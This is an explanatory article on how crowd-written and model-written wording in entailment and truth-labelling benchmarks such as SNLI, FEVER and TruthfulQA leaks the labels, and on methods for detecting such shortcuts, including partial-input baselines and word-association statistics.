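# Wording shortcuts in entailment and true/false benchmarks, and how to check a dataset for them

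## What these benchmarks ask, and how wording comes to give away the answer

A benchmark is a set of questions with known answers that researchers use to compare computer systems. Two kinds test how well a system handles the meaning of text. An entailment benchmark contains pairs of texts, a premise and a hypothesis, labelled by whether the hypothesis follows from the premise, contradicts it, or does neither. A truth-labelling benchmark contains claims or answers labelled true or false, sometimes with evidence.

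These datasets are meant to test whether a system can reach the label by reasoning or by knowing the facts. In many of them, the wording alone partly predicts the label. For example, false claims may contain "not" more often than true ones, or wrong answers may be longer than right ones. A surface feature is a property of the wording that a program can compute without understanding the text, such as the presence of a word, the number of negations, or length. A shortcut is a surface feature, or a combination of them, that predicts the label in a dataset without the reasoning the dataset is meant to test. A model trained on such data can score well by using the shortcut, and you can't tell from the score alone whether it did.

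### Four datasets and what an item looks like

The Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI) is a large entailment benchmark made from photo captions. In *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015) showed each caption, without the photo, to a crowd worker, someone paid to do small tasks online. The worker wrote three new captions: one definitely true of the photo (entailment), one that might be true (neutral), and one definitely false (contradiction). The original caption became the premise and the new ones its hypotheses. One premise is "A woman selling bamboo sticks talking to two men on a loading dock". Its entailed hypothesis is "There are at least three people on a loading dock", the neutral one is "A woman is selling bamboo sticks to help provide for her family", and the contradiction is "A woman is not taking money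 for any of her sticks".

About 2,500 workers produced 570,152 pairs in this way. For roughly a tenth of the pairs, four more workers each added a label, and at least three of the five labels agreed 98% of the time. The labels are therefore mostly sound, and any problem with the dataset lies elsewhere.

Its successor, MultiNLI, has 433,000 pairs and much more varied premises. Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017), in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*, drew the premises from ten genres, including telephone conversations, travel guides, fiction and the 9/11 Commission's report. They gave nearly the same instructions to a pool of 387 workers. Only five genres appear in the training data. The "matched" test set covers those five, and the "mismatched" test set covers the other five.

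FEVER, short for Fact Extraction and VERification, contains 185,445 claims to check against Wikipedia. A system receives only the claim and must find the relevant sentences before answering Supported, Refuted or NotEnoughInfo. One example in Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues (2018) is the claim that the Rodney King riots took place in the most populous county in the USA. Its label is Supported, because one Wikipedia page places the riots in Los Angeles County and another gives that county's rank. The standard for refuting a claim is strict. A sentence calling Shakira a Colombian singer does not refute "Shakira is Canadian", since people can hold two citizenships, and the guidance was to answer NotEnoughInfo. The labels avoid the words "true" and "false" because Wikipedia is only one possible source.

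The questions in *TruthfulQA* come with no evidence. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) wrote 817 of them, in 38 categories, that some people get wrong because of a popular misconception. One is "Can coughing effectively stop a heart attack?" GPT-3, an early large language model from OpenAI, replied that coughing can help, which is false. One true reference answer is "No, 'cough CPR' is ineffective for heart attacks." The researchers took the true reference answers from Wikipedia or another listed source. For the false ones, they also searched the web for misconceptions, superstitions and conspiracy theories on the subject.

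The original multiple-choice version listed several true and several false answers for each question. A 2025 revision pairs one true answer with one false answer. *Judging by the Cover* (Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues, 2026) reports that the revised file contains 790 pairs because 27 questions have no suitable "best incorrect" answer.

### Why a good test score can hide a shortcut

Supervised training means showing a program many labelled examples and adjusting it until its guesses match the labels. A program with enough capacity could do this by memorising the examples, so researchers usually split the data at random, train on one part and test on the other. A high score on the unseen part shows that the program has learned a general pattern, but not which pattern it has learned.

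In a toy example from *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020), Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues trained a small neural network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement. When the researchers broke the link between shape and position, it dropped to random guessing, because it had learned where the object was and ignored its shape. Counting white pixels would also have worked on the original pictures, since the moons were smaller, so no test on pictures from the same source could have shown which rule the network had learned.

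The same is true of text. If "not" is unusually common in the training part's contradictions, a random split will make it about as common in the test part's contradictions. A model that learns to predict contradiction from the word "not" will therefore gain accuracy on both parts.

Dataset builders guard against overlap between training and test data. SNLI keeps each caption in one part only, MultiNLI does the same with premises, and FEVER separates claims by the Wikipedia page they came from. This stops a model from recognising a premise it saw in training, but not from learning the habits of the people who wrote the hypotheses and claims, because the same people wrote both the training and test examples. MultiNLI's mismatched test set has the same weakness. Its premises come from different genres than those in training, but its hypotheses come from the same group of workers answering much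 the same request.

Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019), in *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, tested how much individual writers affect results on MultiNLI and two multiple-choice question sets, OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA. They trained BERT, a strong language model at the time, on some writers' items, tested it on other writers' items, and compared the result with a random split of the same size. On OpenBookQA, accuracy was lower than on the random split for all five groups of unseen writers, by up to 23 percentage points.

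The unseen writers' items might have been harder. To check, Geva and colleagues took the most prolific writers one at a time and moved 10 to 30 percent of each writer's held-out items into the training data. Accuracy on OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA rose by 10 to 20 points, which harder items would not explain. On MultiNLI it barely changed, and they suggest that the dataset's size and its more even spread of work among writers made the model more robust. The MultiNLI result does not rule out wording shortcuts, though, because splitting the data by writer exposes individual quirks but not habits that nearly all the writers share.

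### Reading a score

Accuracy is the share of items that a system labels correctly. It means little without the majority baseline, which is the accuracy from always giving the most common label. SNLI's three labels are almost equally common because every worker wrote one hypothesis of each kind, and Williams and colleagues report a baseline of 34.3% on its test set. Merging "neutral" and "contradiction" into a single label, "does not follow", raises the baseline to 66%.

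The baseline can also differ between parts of one dataset. In FEVER's training data, 80,035 of 145,449 claims are Supported, so always answering Supported would be right 55% of the time. In the development and test data, it would be right 33.3% of the time, because the organisers randomly discarded claims from the larger classes until all three were equal (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2018, *The Fact Extraction and VERification (FEVER) Shared Task*). For TruthfulQA's true and false pairs, the baseline is 50%.

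A second measure, AUC (from "area under the curve"), avoids much of this problem. Most classifiers give each item a score, such as an estimated probability that an answer is true. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counting as half. Suppose two true answers score 0.9 and 0.4, and two false ones score 0.6 and 0.2. The true answer scores higher in three of the four possible true-false pairs, so the AUC is 0.75. Chance is 0.5 and perfect separation is 1. In a dataset with 90 true claims and 10 false ones, a program that gives every claim the same high score reaches 90% accuracy, but its AUC is 0.5, which better reflects its inability to tell true claims from false ones.

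With a small dataset, the result of a single split depends on which items happen to land in the test part. In five-fold cross-validation, the researcher instead divides the data into five parts, trains the classifier on four, tests it on the fifth, and rotates until each part has served as the test once. Grouped cross-validation also keeps related items in the same part. For TruthfulQA, Namjoo and colleagues keep both answers to a question together. Otherwise a classifier could be trained on one answer and tested on a nearly identical one with the opposite label, and the result would partly reflect that overlap.

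### Where the cues come from

In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) showed that a classifier can often predict the label from the hypothesis alone. They then looked at which words and sentence lengths went with each label. The patterns suggest that crowd workers used a few simple strategies to write the hypotheses.

A worker who needs a sentence that is certainly true can replace a specific detail with a vaguer one. A dog becomes an animal, a guitar becomes an instrument, a beach becomes "outdoors", and exact numbers become "some" or "at least". A quick way to write a contradiction is to negate the premise with a word like "nobody", "no", "never" or "nothing". Another is to choose an activity that excludes most others, such as sleeping. "Cat" also turns up in contradictions, probably because so many of the photos show dogs.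 A neutral hypothesis needs a detail that the premise leaves open, so workers added adjectives such as "tall" or "sad", or a reason for the action. In the hypotheses about the bamboo seller, a woman and two men become "at least three people", the neutral sentence adds a purpose, and the contradiction adds "not".

These strategies also affect the length of the hypotheses. Adding a detail makes a sentence longer, and the median neutral hypothesis in SNLI has 9 tokens (words or punctuation marks). Generalising often means deleting words, and 60% of entailed hypotheses have 7 tokens or fewer. Every word appears in the premise in 8.8% of entailed hypotheses, compared with 0.2% of the others.

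The workers' strategies are inferred from the text they wrote, since nobody watched them write it. The instructions support this inference. Every SNLI worker saw the same worked example, a caption about two dogs running through a field. Its true alternative was "There are animals outdoors", its possible one had puppies running "to catch a stick", and its false one put the pets on a couch. The true alternative generalises and drops the number, and the possible one adds a purpose. Gururangan and colleagues think the example probably primed the workers. They also point out that none of this makes any particular pair incorrect. "A woman is not taking money for any of her sticks" does contradict its premise. The problem is that too many of the dataset's contradictions work in the same way.

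FEVER's cues have a slightly different origin, because the writers did not choose the labels. Annotators first extracted a claim from a Wikipedia sentence and then altered it in six ways: rephrasing it, negating it, substituting something similar, substituting something dissimilar, making it more specific, and making it more general. In a second stage, annotators labelled the results against Wikipedia. The guidelines illustrate the alterations with "Barack Obama toured the UK". Rephrasing that claim or making it more general leaves it true. Changing the country to France gives a claim that could be true or false, because Obama may have visited both. Negating a true claim makes it false almost by definition, so negations are concentrated among the refuted claims.

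FEVER's designers anticipated part of this problem. In trials, most annotators struggled to write negations that did more than add "not", so Thorne and colleagues redesigned the interface to highlight any altered claim containing the word, to discourage its use. They also banned cautious phrases such as "might be" and "it is reported that", which should keep hedging from becoming a strong cue in FEVER, even if negation becomes one.

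Replacing the human writers with language models does not remove the problem. In *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference*, Proebsting and Poliak (2024) gave GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral 7B the instructions that SNLI's workers had received. The models generalised, negated and added details much as people had, but repeated themselves far more. GPT-4 used the phrase "swimming in a pool" in more than 10,000 contradictions. If the 133,629 training pairs divide evenly among the three labels, that is over a fifth of the contradictions it wrote. Some of the words that best predicted the label, including "couch" and "catch", came from the worked example in the prompt.

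The instructions may cause the cues, whoever follows them, or the models may have picked up the cues from SNLI during training. Proebsting and Poliak had hoped to test the second explanation using models with public training data, but those models could not write accurate entailments. The hypotheses the two researchers did collect shared few words with SNLI's for the same premises, so the models did not copy SNLI wholesale, but they may have absorbed its style.

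A dataset can also take its true answers from people and its false ones from a machine. For the question-answering part of *HaluEval* (2023), a benchmark of hallucinated answers, ChatGPT wrote the false answers. Its instructions allowed them to be about five words longer than the right ones, but according to Namjoo and colleagues they averaged 11.2 words against 2.3. Anyone can therefore sort most of the answers by length, without reading the questions. The instructions may not explain the whole gap, because *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) reports that wrong answers also tend to be longer when a model is simply answering questions and hasn't been asked to make anything up.

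In TruthfulQA, negation can give away the true answer, because a question built around a misconception invites a false "yes" and the natural true reply is a denial. Lin and colleagues print eight sample questions, each with a false answer from GPT-3 and a true reference answer. Five of the true answers contain a negation, such as "Nothing in particular happens if you crack your knuckles a lot". Only one of the false answers does, and its question also contains the word "not". Eight hand-picked examples are weak evidence, but the reason for the pattern applies to questions about misconceptions in general. Because the negations come from the subject rather than from careless writing, more careful writing would not remove them all. Some logic problems have cues that are just as hard to separate from the task.

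How much harm a cue does depends on how people use the dataset. It is an extrinsic test if they only score a method on it and don't use its labels to build, tune or prompt that method. If they use the labels to fit, tune, select or prompt the method, the labels are a training signal, and the method can learn any shortcut in them.

Lin and colleagues designed TruthfulQA for the first use. For their baseline results, they did not train on its questions, include examples from it in the prompt, or tune prompts or settings on it. But human grading is expensive, so they trained an automatic grader, GPT-judge, to mark answers true or false. Its training data included 6,900 examples built from the benchmark's reference answers.

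## Hiding part of the input and seeing what can still be predicted

The usual first check is to hide part of the input that a system should need, such as the premise of an entailment pair, and train a classifier on the rest. If the label depends on how two texts relate, a classifier that sees only one of them should do no better than the majority baseline. If it does better, the visible text contains clues to the label. Researchers call this classifier a partial-input baseline, or more specifically a hypothesis-only baseline when they hide the premise and a claim-only baseline when they hide the evidence for a claim.

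### Running the check

Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, list four steps: choosing which part of the input to keep, cutting every training and test example down to that part, training a model from scratch on the shortened training examples, and testing it on the shortened test examples. The result needs to be compared with the majority baseline of the test examples, which may differ from the baseline of the training examples, as it does in FEVER.

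The visible part should be the text the annotators wrote, because it contains their habits of wording. In SNLI, showing only the premises would reveal nothing about the labels, since each premise comes with one hypothesis for each label. Some later datasets have new or edited text in both the premises and the hypotheses. For these, Saxon, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *PECO*, trained a separate classifier on each.

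It helps to train both a simple classifier and a strong one. A simple classifier such as fastText treats a text as an unordered collection of words and two-word phrases. If it succeeds, the cues are simple and probably easy to find. A strong classifier such as BERT also uses word order, grammar and what it learned in pretraining. It can pick up cues that the simple one misses, but those cues are harder to identify.

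With a large language model, it is tempting to skip the training and just ask for the label with part of the input missing. That measures what the model already does, which can be far less than the data allow. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, tried both approaches on MMLU-Pro, a set of exam-style questions with ten answer options each. They showed a small language model, Qwen3-4B, the options without the question. It picked the right option 23% of the time when they only prompted it, and 41% of the time after they trained it. Chance is 10%. (Where a benchmark had no training data, they split its test items in half, trained on one half and tested on the other.)

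The difference matters when people use the check to clean a dataset. HellaSwag tests whether a model can choose the most plausible ending to a passage, and GoldenSwag is a subset of it, filtered to have fewer flaws. Models prompted with only the endings do worse on GoldenSwag than on HellaSwag. But the classifier that Chandak and colleagues trained reached 93% on GoldenSwag and 87% on HellaSwag, so the filtering had left the cues in place or even strengthened them.

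*SEA-NLI* (2026), an entailment benchmark about Southeast Asian cultures, reports hypothesis-only F1 scores of 21% to 29%, below the 33.3% expected from random guessing, and concludes that the dataset is robust against simple artifacts. F1 combines how many of a label's items a model finds with how often it is right when it gives that label. With three equally common labels, a model that gives every item the same label has an average F1 of about 17%. The low scores may therefore only mean that the models kept answering "neutral" when they had no premise. Low scores from models trained on the hypotheses would be better evidence of a clean dataset.

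### What the check found in the early benchmarks

In 2018, Gururangan and colleagues trained a fastText classifier on SNLI's hypotheses alone. It labelled 67.0% of the test pairs correctly, against a majority baseline of 34.3%. On MultiNLI it reached 53.9% on the matched test set and 52.3% on the mismatched one, where the baselines are about 35%. Two other classifiers gave similar results.

Guessing gets about a third of items right, so a score of 67% overstates the share of items whose labels can be determined from cues. If cues determined the label for some items and the classifier guessed on the rest, these scores would require cues to determine about half of SNLI and 29% of MultiNLI's matched set. Most real cues only make a label more or less likely, but these figures give a better sense of scale than raw accuracy does.

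Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018) ran the check on ten datasets in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*. They used InferSent, a neural network that had done well on SNLI, and gave it only the hypotheses. Workers wrote the hypotheses for two of the datasets, SNLI and MultiNLI. For five others, programs produced or paired the sentences and people only judged the pairs. The remaining three were converted automatically from datasets built for other language tasks. The table gives percent accuracy on the test data, except for MultiNLI, which uses the matched development data.

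| Dataset | Origin | Labelled pairs | Majority baseline | Hypothesis only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | written by workers | 550,000 | 34.3 | 69.0 |
| MultiNLI | written by workers | 425,000 | 35.5 | 55.5 |
| SPR | converted | 150,000 | 65.4 | 86.6 |
| FN+ | converted | 150,000 | 57.5 | 61.1 |
| JOCI | judged by people | 30,000 | 57.3 | 62.6 |
| SciTail | judged by people | 25,000 | 60.0 | 66.6 |
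| SICK | judged by people | 10,000 | 56.9 | 56.9 |
| MPE | judged by people | 10,000 | 42.4 | 42.4 |
| ADD-1 | judged by people | 5,000 | 85.3 | 85.3 |
| DPR | converted | 3,400 | 50.0 | 50.0 |

The classifier beat the majority baseline on six of the ten datasets. The gains were largest on SPR and on the two datasets where workers wrote the hypotheses. On SPR, it even beat the best published result (80.6%) from a system that saw both sentences.

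The four datasets with no gain are also the smallest, so the classifier may have had too few examples to learn from. A later result on SICK supports this explanation. Saxon and colleagues trained a stronger model, RoBERTa-large, on its hypotheses and reached 60.0%, against a majority baseline that they put at 56.0%. SICK has about 4,900 test pairs, so a gain of that size is unlikely to be luck.

FN+ shows why it is worth training a classifier before looking for particular words. Few common words in it are strongly associated with either label, but its makers created the false hypotheses by replacing a word with one that was not a paraphrase of it, which often produced broken sentences such as "That is the way the system creations". Poliak and colleagues read 200 of the hypotheses. Of the 50 that the classifier had correctly labelled as entailed, 88% were grammatical, compared with 20% of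 the 50 it had correctly labelled as not entailed. The classifier had probably learned to detect bad grammar, which a list of suspicious words would not have revealed.

*Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models* (Schuster, Shah et al., 2019) reports that BERT, trained on FEVER claims without any evidence, labelled 61.7% of the development claims correctly, against a baseline of 33.3%. The leading system in the FEVER competition, which read the evidence, scored only about 8 points higher.

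The problem persisted after these results. Saxon and colleagues tested ten datasets, several of them newer, and on every one a classifier could beat the majority baseline using at least one side of the sentence pair alone. On OCNLI, a Chinese entailment benchmark from 2020, a classifier scored 61.5% from the hypotheses alone, against a baseline of 36.8%. On ANLI the score was 48.2% against 33.5%, even though its makers collected the hypotheses with a model in the loop to make them hard for machines.

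They reported each result both as points above the majority baseline and as a share of the accuracy that the same kind of model reaches with both sentences. These measures can rank datasets differently. With only the hypothesis, the model scores 37.8 points above the baseline on SNLI and reaches 79% of full accuracy, compared with 14.7 points and 89% on ANLI. ANLI looks worse on the second measure mainly because it is hard. The model gets only 54.0% with both sentences, so always guessing the most common label would achieve 62% of that accuracy. Points above the baseline are the safer figure to compare across datasets.

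A high score with the premise hidden shows that a model could do well from the hypothesis alone, but not that a model given both ignores the premise. Finding that out requires a separate experiment on the model itself. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, rewrote premises so that the correct label changed while the hypothesis stayed the same. A RoBERTa model trained on whole pairs mostly adjusted its predictions to the new premise. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) covers more tasks and finds that some models trained on full inputs do rely on cues in one part, depending on the task and the data.

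### Text written by language models

Proebsting and Poliak had GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral 7B write new hypotheses for SNLI's premises, then ran the same check on them. They trained a BERT classifier and a Naive Bayes classifier, a simple method that adds up the evidence from single words. For comparison, they also trained both on part of the original SNLI.

| Who wrote the hypotheses | Naive Bayes, hypothesis only | BERT, hypothesis only |
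|---|---|---|
| SNLI's workers | 64% | 72% |
| Mistral 7B | 80% | 86% |
| Llama 2 | 85% | 91% |
| GPT-4 | 92% | 96% |

A classifier that never sees the premise is almost always right on GPT-4's data. Bad labels don't explain this, because when Proebsting and Poliak checked 300 pairs from each dataset by hand, they agreed with 94.3% of GPT-4's labels and 92.7% of SNLI's. The dataset with the most accurate labels was also the easiest to predict from the hypothesis alone, so a dataset can pass a manual label check and still contain shortcuts.

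They also tested each classifier on the other datasets. The BERT classifier trained on the workers' hypotheses scored 88% on GPT-4's hypotheses but 72% on new ones from the workers, as one would expect if GPT-4 repeats the workers' strategies more often than they do. Classifiers trained on the models' hypotheses scored only 51% to 65% on the workers' hypotheses in SNLI, perhaps because people use a wider range of cues.

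Errors that a model writes on request have a similar weakness. In the benchmark Who&When Pro, the task is to find the step in an AI agent's log that caused the agent to fail. Who&When Pro produced the failures by adding an instruction to the agent's prompt at one step, so that the underlying language model wrote a faulty step there. Finding that step should require comparing it with others. In one run, for example, the agent says a book is ready to be placed, although an earlier step shows that the book isn't there.

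Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, trained a simple classifier on the words of one step at a time and tested it on tasks outside its training data. It picked the faulty step in all 311 runs of an agent that plays text games, while GPT-4.1, which read the whole log of each run, picked the right step in 58.8% of them. Deleting phrases that recurred across faulty steps, such as "repetitive loop", only lowered the classifier's score to 98.4%. The classifier gave the most weight to ordinary words such as "already", "so" and "now", which few people would have thought to check.

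Naturally occurring errors may be harder to recognise this way. On a second benchmark, AFTraj, a similar classifier found 65.7% of the inserted errors but only 20.0% of those that agents made on their own. Part of that 45.7-point gap comes from the subject matter, since all the failures on coding tasks were inserted. On agentic tasks alone, the gap was 12.5 points, which could be chance because there were only 68 failures.

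### Telling knowledge from wording

A classifier can sometimes get the label right without the premise or the evidence by using general knowledge about the world. Some hypotheses in SPR say whether a participant in an event was sentient. Poliak and colleagues' classifier correctly accepted "Mr. Falls was sentient" and rejected "The campaign was sentient" without the premise, because people are sentient and campaigns are not. These items are therefore poor tests of entailment, but the classifier is using a fact about people and campaigns, not a quirk of the dataset's writers. The same issue is more serious for benchmarks such as TruthfulQA, where many answers are true or false even without the question.

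Schuster and colleagues tried to measure how much knowledge contributed to the claim-only result on FEVER. BERT was unsuitable because it had trained on Wikipedia, the source of FEVER's claims. They instead used InferSent, which represents each word as a list of numbers. In one version, these numbers came from GloVe, a ready-made set that was computed from a large body of text and gives similar numbers to words with related meanings. In the other version, the numbers started out random, so the network had no information about any word before training on the claims.

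The GloVe version scored 57.3% and the random version 54.1%, against a baseline of 33.3%. Nearly 21 of the 24 points above the baseline therefore remain without any outside knowledge of words. The other 3 points may not come from knowledge about the world, because GloVe also represents "refused" and "declined" as similar, which helps a network spread a wording cue from one word to another. The random version could still have learned facts from the training claims, but FEVER keeps claims from the same Wikipedia page in the same split, which limits how useful those facts would be on the development claims, so wording is the better explanation for most of the score.

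With current language models, starting from random numbers is no longer practical, since a model without its earlier training can barely read. Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, a paper they revised in 2026, use subtraction instead. They extended the hypothesis-only check from entailment to benchmarks of questions about images and videos, where the picture is the part to hide. Their test-set stress test works like this:

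1. Remove the images or videos, leaving the text of each question and its answer options.
2. Have a language model, Qwen2-7B, answer from the text alone, with no further training. This gives its zero-shot score, which reflects what it could already do.
3. Train the model on the test questions and their correct answers with five-fold cross-validation, so that each question's score comes from a copy that did not train on it.
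4. Average these scores and subtract the zero-shot score.

For a multiple-choice question, the score is the probability that the model gives to the correct option. For a question with a numerical answer, the score depends on how close the model's number is to the correct one. The difference in step 4 estimates how much a model can learn from patterns in the test set. The trained copies are only for auditing, since they were trained on answers that no system under test should have access to. Training on the test set is also practical because most of these benchmarks have no training data, and a small test set can have its own quirks.

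VSI-Bench asks about sizes, distances and positions in videos of indoor scenes. Without the videos, Qwen2-7B scored 24.7 before training and 42.7 after it, a gain of 17.9 points before rounding. Most of the benchmark's questions come from templates, and the answers are unevenly distributed. For instance, more than half of the "how many" questions have the answer "2", which a model can learn without seeing the videos.

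On MMMU, a benchmark of questions from many academic subjects, the same procedure by contrast moved the model's score only from 34.2 to 33.6, so the model learned almost nothing from the other questions. Yet GPT-4o answered 52.3% of MMMU's multiple-choice questions correctly without the images. Brown and colleagues attribute this mostly to knowledge from earlier training. They show that larger language models do better on MMMU without the images, while size makes no difference on VSI-Bench. Some of the questions may also have been in GPT-4o's training data, which this method can't rule out.

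A zero-shot test alone would not have shown the difference between VSI-Bench and MMStar, whose makers had removed questions that language models could answer without the image. The model's zero-shot scores, 25.5 on VSI-Bench's multiple-choice questions and 24.2 on MMStar, both look like guessing. After training, the score rose by 13.6 points on VSI-Bench but by only 5.4 on MMStar.

The exact size of a gain is uncertain. On another benchmark, CV-Bench, it ranged from about 13 to 18 points when Brown and colleagues repeated the training or changed how they divided the questions. Part of a gain can also come from learning to answer in the expected format. On MMMU, the loss of 0.7 points becomes a gain of 5.4 when the score is the share of correct answers instead of an average of probabilities. The VSI-Bench result is more robust. Keeping all questions about the same scene in the same part, as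 in grouped cross-validation, reduces the gain only from 17.9 to 17.0 points.

The subtraction also separates what the model could do before from what it learned from this test set, which is only roughly the same as separating knowledge from wording. Some of what the model learns from the test set is knowledge. Dishwashers are all about the same size, so a model that learns their typical size from VSI-Bench has learned something true about dishwashers, although it still hasn't looked at the video. A model may also already have test-taking habits, such as picking the odd one out, which count towards its zero-shot score and are removed by the subtraction. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (2025) found that reasoning models choosing among answer options without the question use a mixture of simple shortcuts and less troubling strategies. It is therefore best to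 report the zero-shot score and the gain separately, because a high zero-shot score is a reason to inspect the items themselves, while a large gain suggests patterns in the dataset.

The procedure also works without pictures. For an entailment benchmark, you hide the premise and keep the other steps the same. Brown and colleagues also use each question's score to decide which questions to remove.

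### Why a low score does not clear a dataset

A low score is much harder to interpret than a high one, because a classifier that sees part of the input can only find cues in that part. Feng and colleagues built two artificial datasets to show how misleading a low score can be.

For the first, they made three copies of every SNLI example, gave each copy a different label, and replaced each premise with the name of its label. The premise for "Animals are outdoors" is "Entailment" in one copy, "Neutral" in another and "Contradiction" in the third. A hypothesis-only classifier can do no better than chance because each hypothesis appears equally often with all three labels, but a model given the whole pair can get the label from the premise.

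A premise-only classifier would catch that trick, so in the second dataset they hid the label in a combination. They put one code word in the premise (A, C or E) and another in the hypothesis (B, D or F), and the pair of code words determines the label:

| | B in hypothesis | D in hypothesis | F in hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A in premise** | entailment | neutral | contradiction |
| **C in premise** | contradiction | entailment | neutral |
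| **E in premise** | neutral | contradiction | entailment |

Each label appears once in every row and every column, so neither code word alone helps predict the label. In an extreme version, the examples consist only of these nine combinations. Premise-only and hypothesis-only classifiers then stay at chance, while a model given both code words gets every example right by memorising nine entries.

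Nobody would build a real benchmark like this, so Feng and colleagues looked for something similar in SNLI. Their BERT classifier reached 70.10% accuracy from the hypothesis alone and 88.28% from the whole pair. When they added only the last noun of the premise to the hypothesis, it reached 74.6% and solved 15% of the items it had missed before. Researchers often call the items that a hypothesis-only model misses "hard" and treat them as the clean part of the dataset.

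In one of these items, the premise is about a boy smiling at the camera and the hypothesis is "The young boy is crying". The classifier answered entailment from the hypothesis alone, but correctly answered contradiction once the word "camera" was added. The training examples it represented most similarly were other captions about children and cameras, paired with hypotheses about crying. Feng and colleagues count this as an artifact because the word "camera" does not contradict crying. People tend to smile at cameras, so the word arguably carries some real information about the premise, and Feng and colleagues' figure of 15% probably includes some such items. Still, a model that answers from the word "camera" has not compared the two sentences, and no hypothesis-only classifier could have found that pattern.

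In fact-checking datasets, a claim labeled NotEnoughInfo has no sentence that settles it, so the dataset's builders must decide what to supply as evidence. Qiu, Han and Huang (2026), in *Evidence Absence Is Not Evidence Insufficiency*, compared several ways of doing this on SciFact, a benchmark of scientific claims. The options included a fixed placeholder, an unrelated passage, and a passage that shares many words with the claim but doesn't settle it. The researchers kept the claims the same in every version, so a claim-only classifier can't distinguish a careless version from a careful one.

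The choice greatly affected models that read both texts. When DeBERTa, a successor to BERT, was trained on the placeholder version, it learned to recognise the placeholder and labelled every new placeholder item correctly. But it failed on all 54 items in which human annotators had confirmed that the evidence was relevant but insufficient, mostly answering that the evidence supported the claim. When it was trained with unrelated passages instead, it got only 22% right. The placeholder version was deliberately crude, but the results show how large an effect a claim-only baseline can miss.

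An evidence-only classifier would easily detect the placeholder. It would have much more trouble detecting the unrelated passages, because whether a passage is unrelated depends on the claim. The two cases correspond closely to Feng and colleagues' artificial datasets. Hiding each part in turn therefore helps find the first kind of cue but not the second. To find the second kind, a researcher has to think of a specific pattern, such as how many words the claim and the evidence share, and test for it.

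A low score is only a lower limit on what a better classifier could find, even in the visible part of the input, as both Chandak and colleagues and Brown and colleagues point out about their own results. SICK's hypotheses seemed free of shortcuts until someone tried a stronger model. Feng and colleagues observe that a complete list of tests would amount to a set of rules that solves the task, so no one can list every pattern in advance. A low score shows only that a particular classifier, trained on a particular number of examples of the visible part, did not beat the majority baseline.

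## Finding the words and phrasings that carry the label

A partial-input baseline can show that the wording predicts the label, but not which words are responsible. Finding them starts with counting how often each word occurs with each label. In a dataset with three equally common labels, a word unrelated to the label should occur with each of them about a third of the time. Several measures can rank suspicious words from these counts, and different measures can produce very different rankings.

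### Measures that rank words

Pointwise mutual information (PMI) compares how often a word w and a label l occur together with how often they would if they were unrelated:

PMI(w, l) = log [ p(w, l) / (p(w) · p(l)) ] = log [ p(l | w) / p(l) ]

Here p(l | w) is the share of the word's occurrences that have the label, and p(l) is the label's share overall. PMI is 0 if the word carries no information about the label. With three equally common labels, the maximum PMI is log 3, or about 1.1, which a word reaches if it occurs with only one label. All logarithms here are natural.

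A word that occurs once reaches that maximum automatically, so a plain PMI ranking fills up with rare words. When Gururangan and colleagues used PMI to find cue words in SNLI and MultiNLI, they added 100 to each raw count. A word that occurs once, in a contradiction, then has a count of 101 for contradiction and 100 for each of the other two labels, and drops down the list. The choice of 100 is arbitrary, and it affects how common a word must be to make the list. Even with this smoothing, none of SNLI's five top-ranked words for contradiction appears in more than 3.2% of the contradictions, so the high hypothesis-only scores must come from many cues.

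Local mutual information (LMI) deals with rare words by multiplying by the joint frequency:

LMI(w, l) = p(w, l) · log [ p(l | w) / p(l) ]

Schuster and colleagues used it to rank two-word phrases, or bigrams, in FEVER's claims. The top phrase for the Refuted label was "did not", and 83% of its occurrences in the training data were in refuted claims. The next four were "yet to" (90%), "does not" (78%), "refused to" (87%) and "failed to" (88%). In the development data, a third of the claims are refuted, but at least 65% of the occurrences of each of the top ten phrases were in refuted claims. FEVER's interface discouraged annotators from using "not", and five of the ten phrases express a negation without it, so a search for "not" alone would have missed them.

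LMI has the opposite weakness to PMI, because very common phrases can top the list with only a slight skew. Román Jaimes (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling*, ranked SNLI's bigrams for contradiction and found "in the" in first place. It occurs 33,127 times, 42% of them in contradictions. "Nobody is", which occurs 1,784 times and always in contradictions, came only sixth. Román Jaimes therefore replaced the joint frequency with its logarithm:

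LF-LMI(w, l) = log count(w, l) · log [ p(l | w) / p(l) ]

This puts "nobody is" first, followed by "is sleeping", "at home", "are sleeping" and "watching tv". Every phrase in the new top fifteen occurs in contradictions at least 83% of the time. Five of the fifteen contain a negation, compared with one in the LMI list.

### Testing whether a skew could be chance

These rankings have no natural cut-off between a real cue and an accident. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, used a standard statistical test instead:

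z = (p̂ − p₀) / √( p₀(1 − p₀) / n )

Here n is the number of times the word occurs, p̂ is the share of those occurrences with the label, and p₀ is the share expected if the word and the label are unrelated, which is 1/3 in SNLI. The denominator is the standard deviation of p̂, or how far it typically varies from p₀ by chance, so z is the number of standard deviations between p̂ and p₀.

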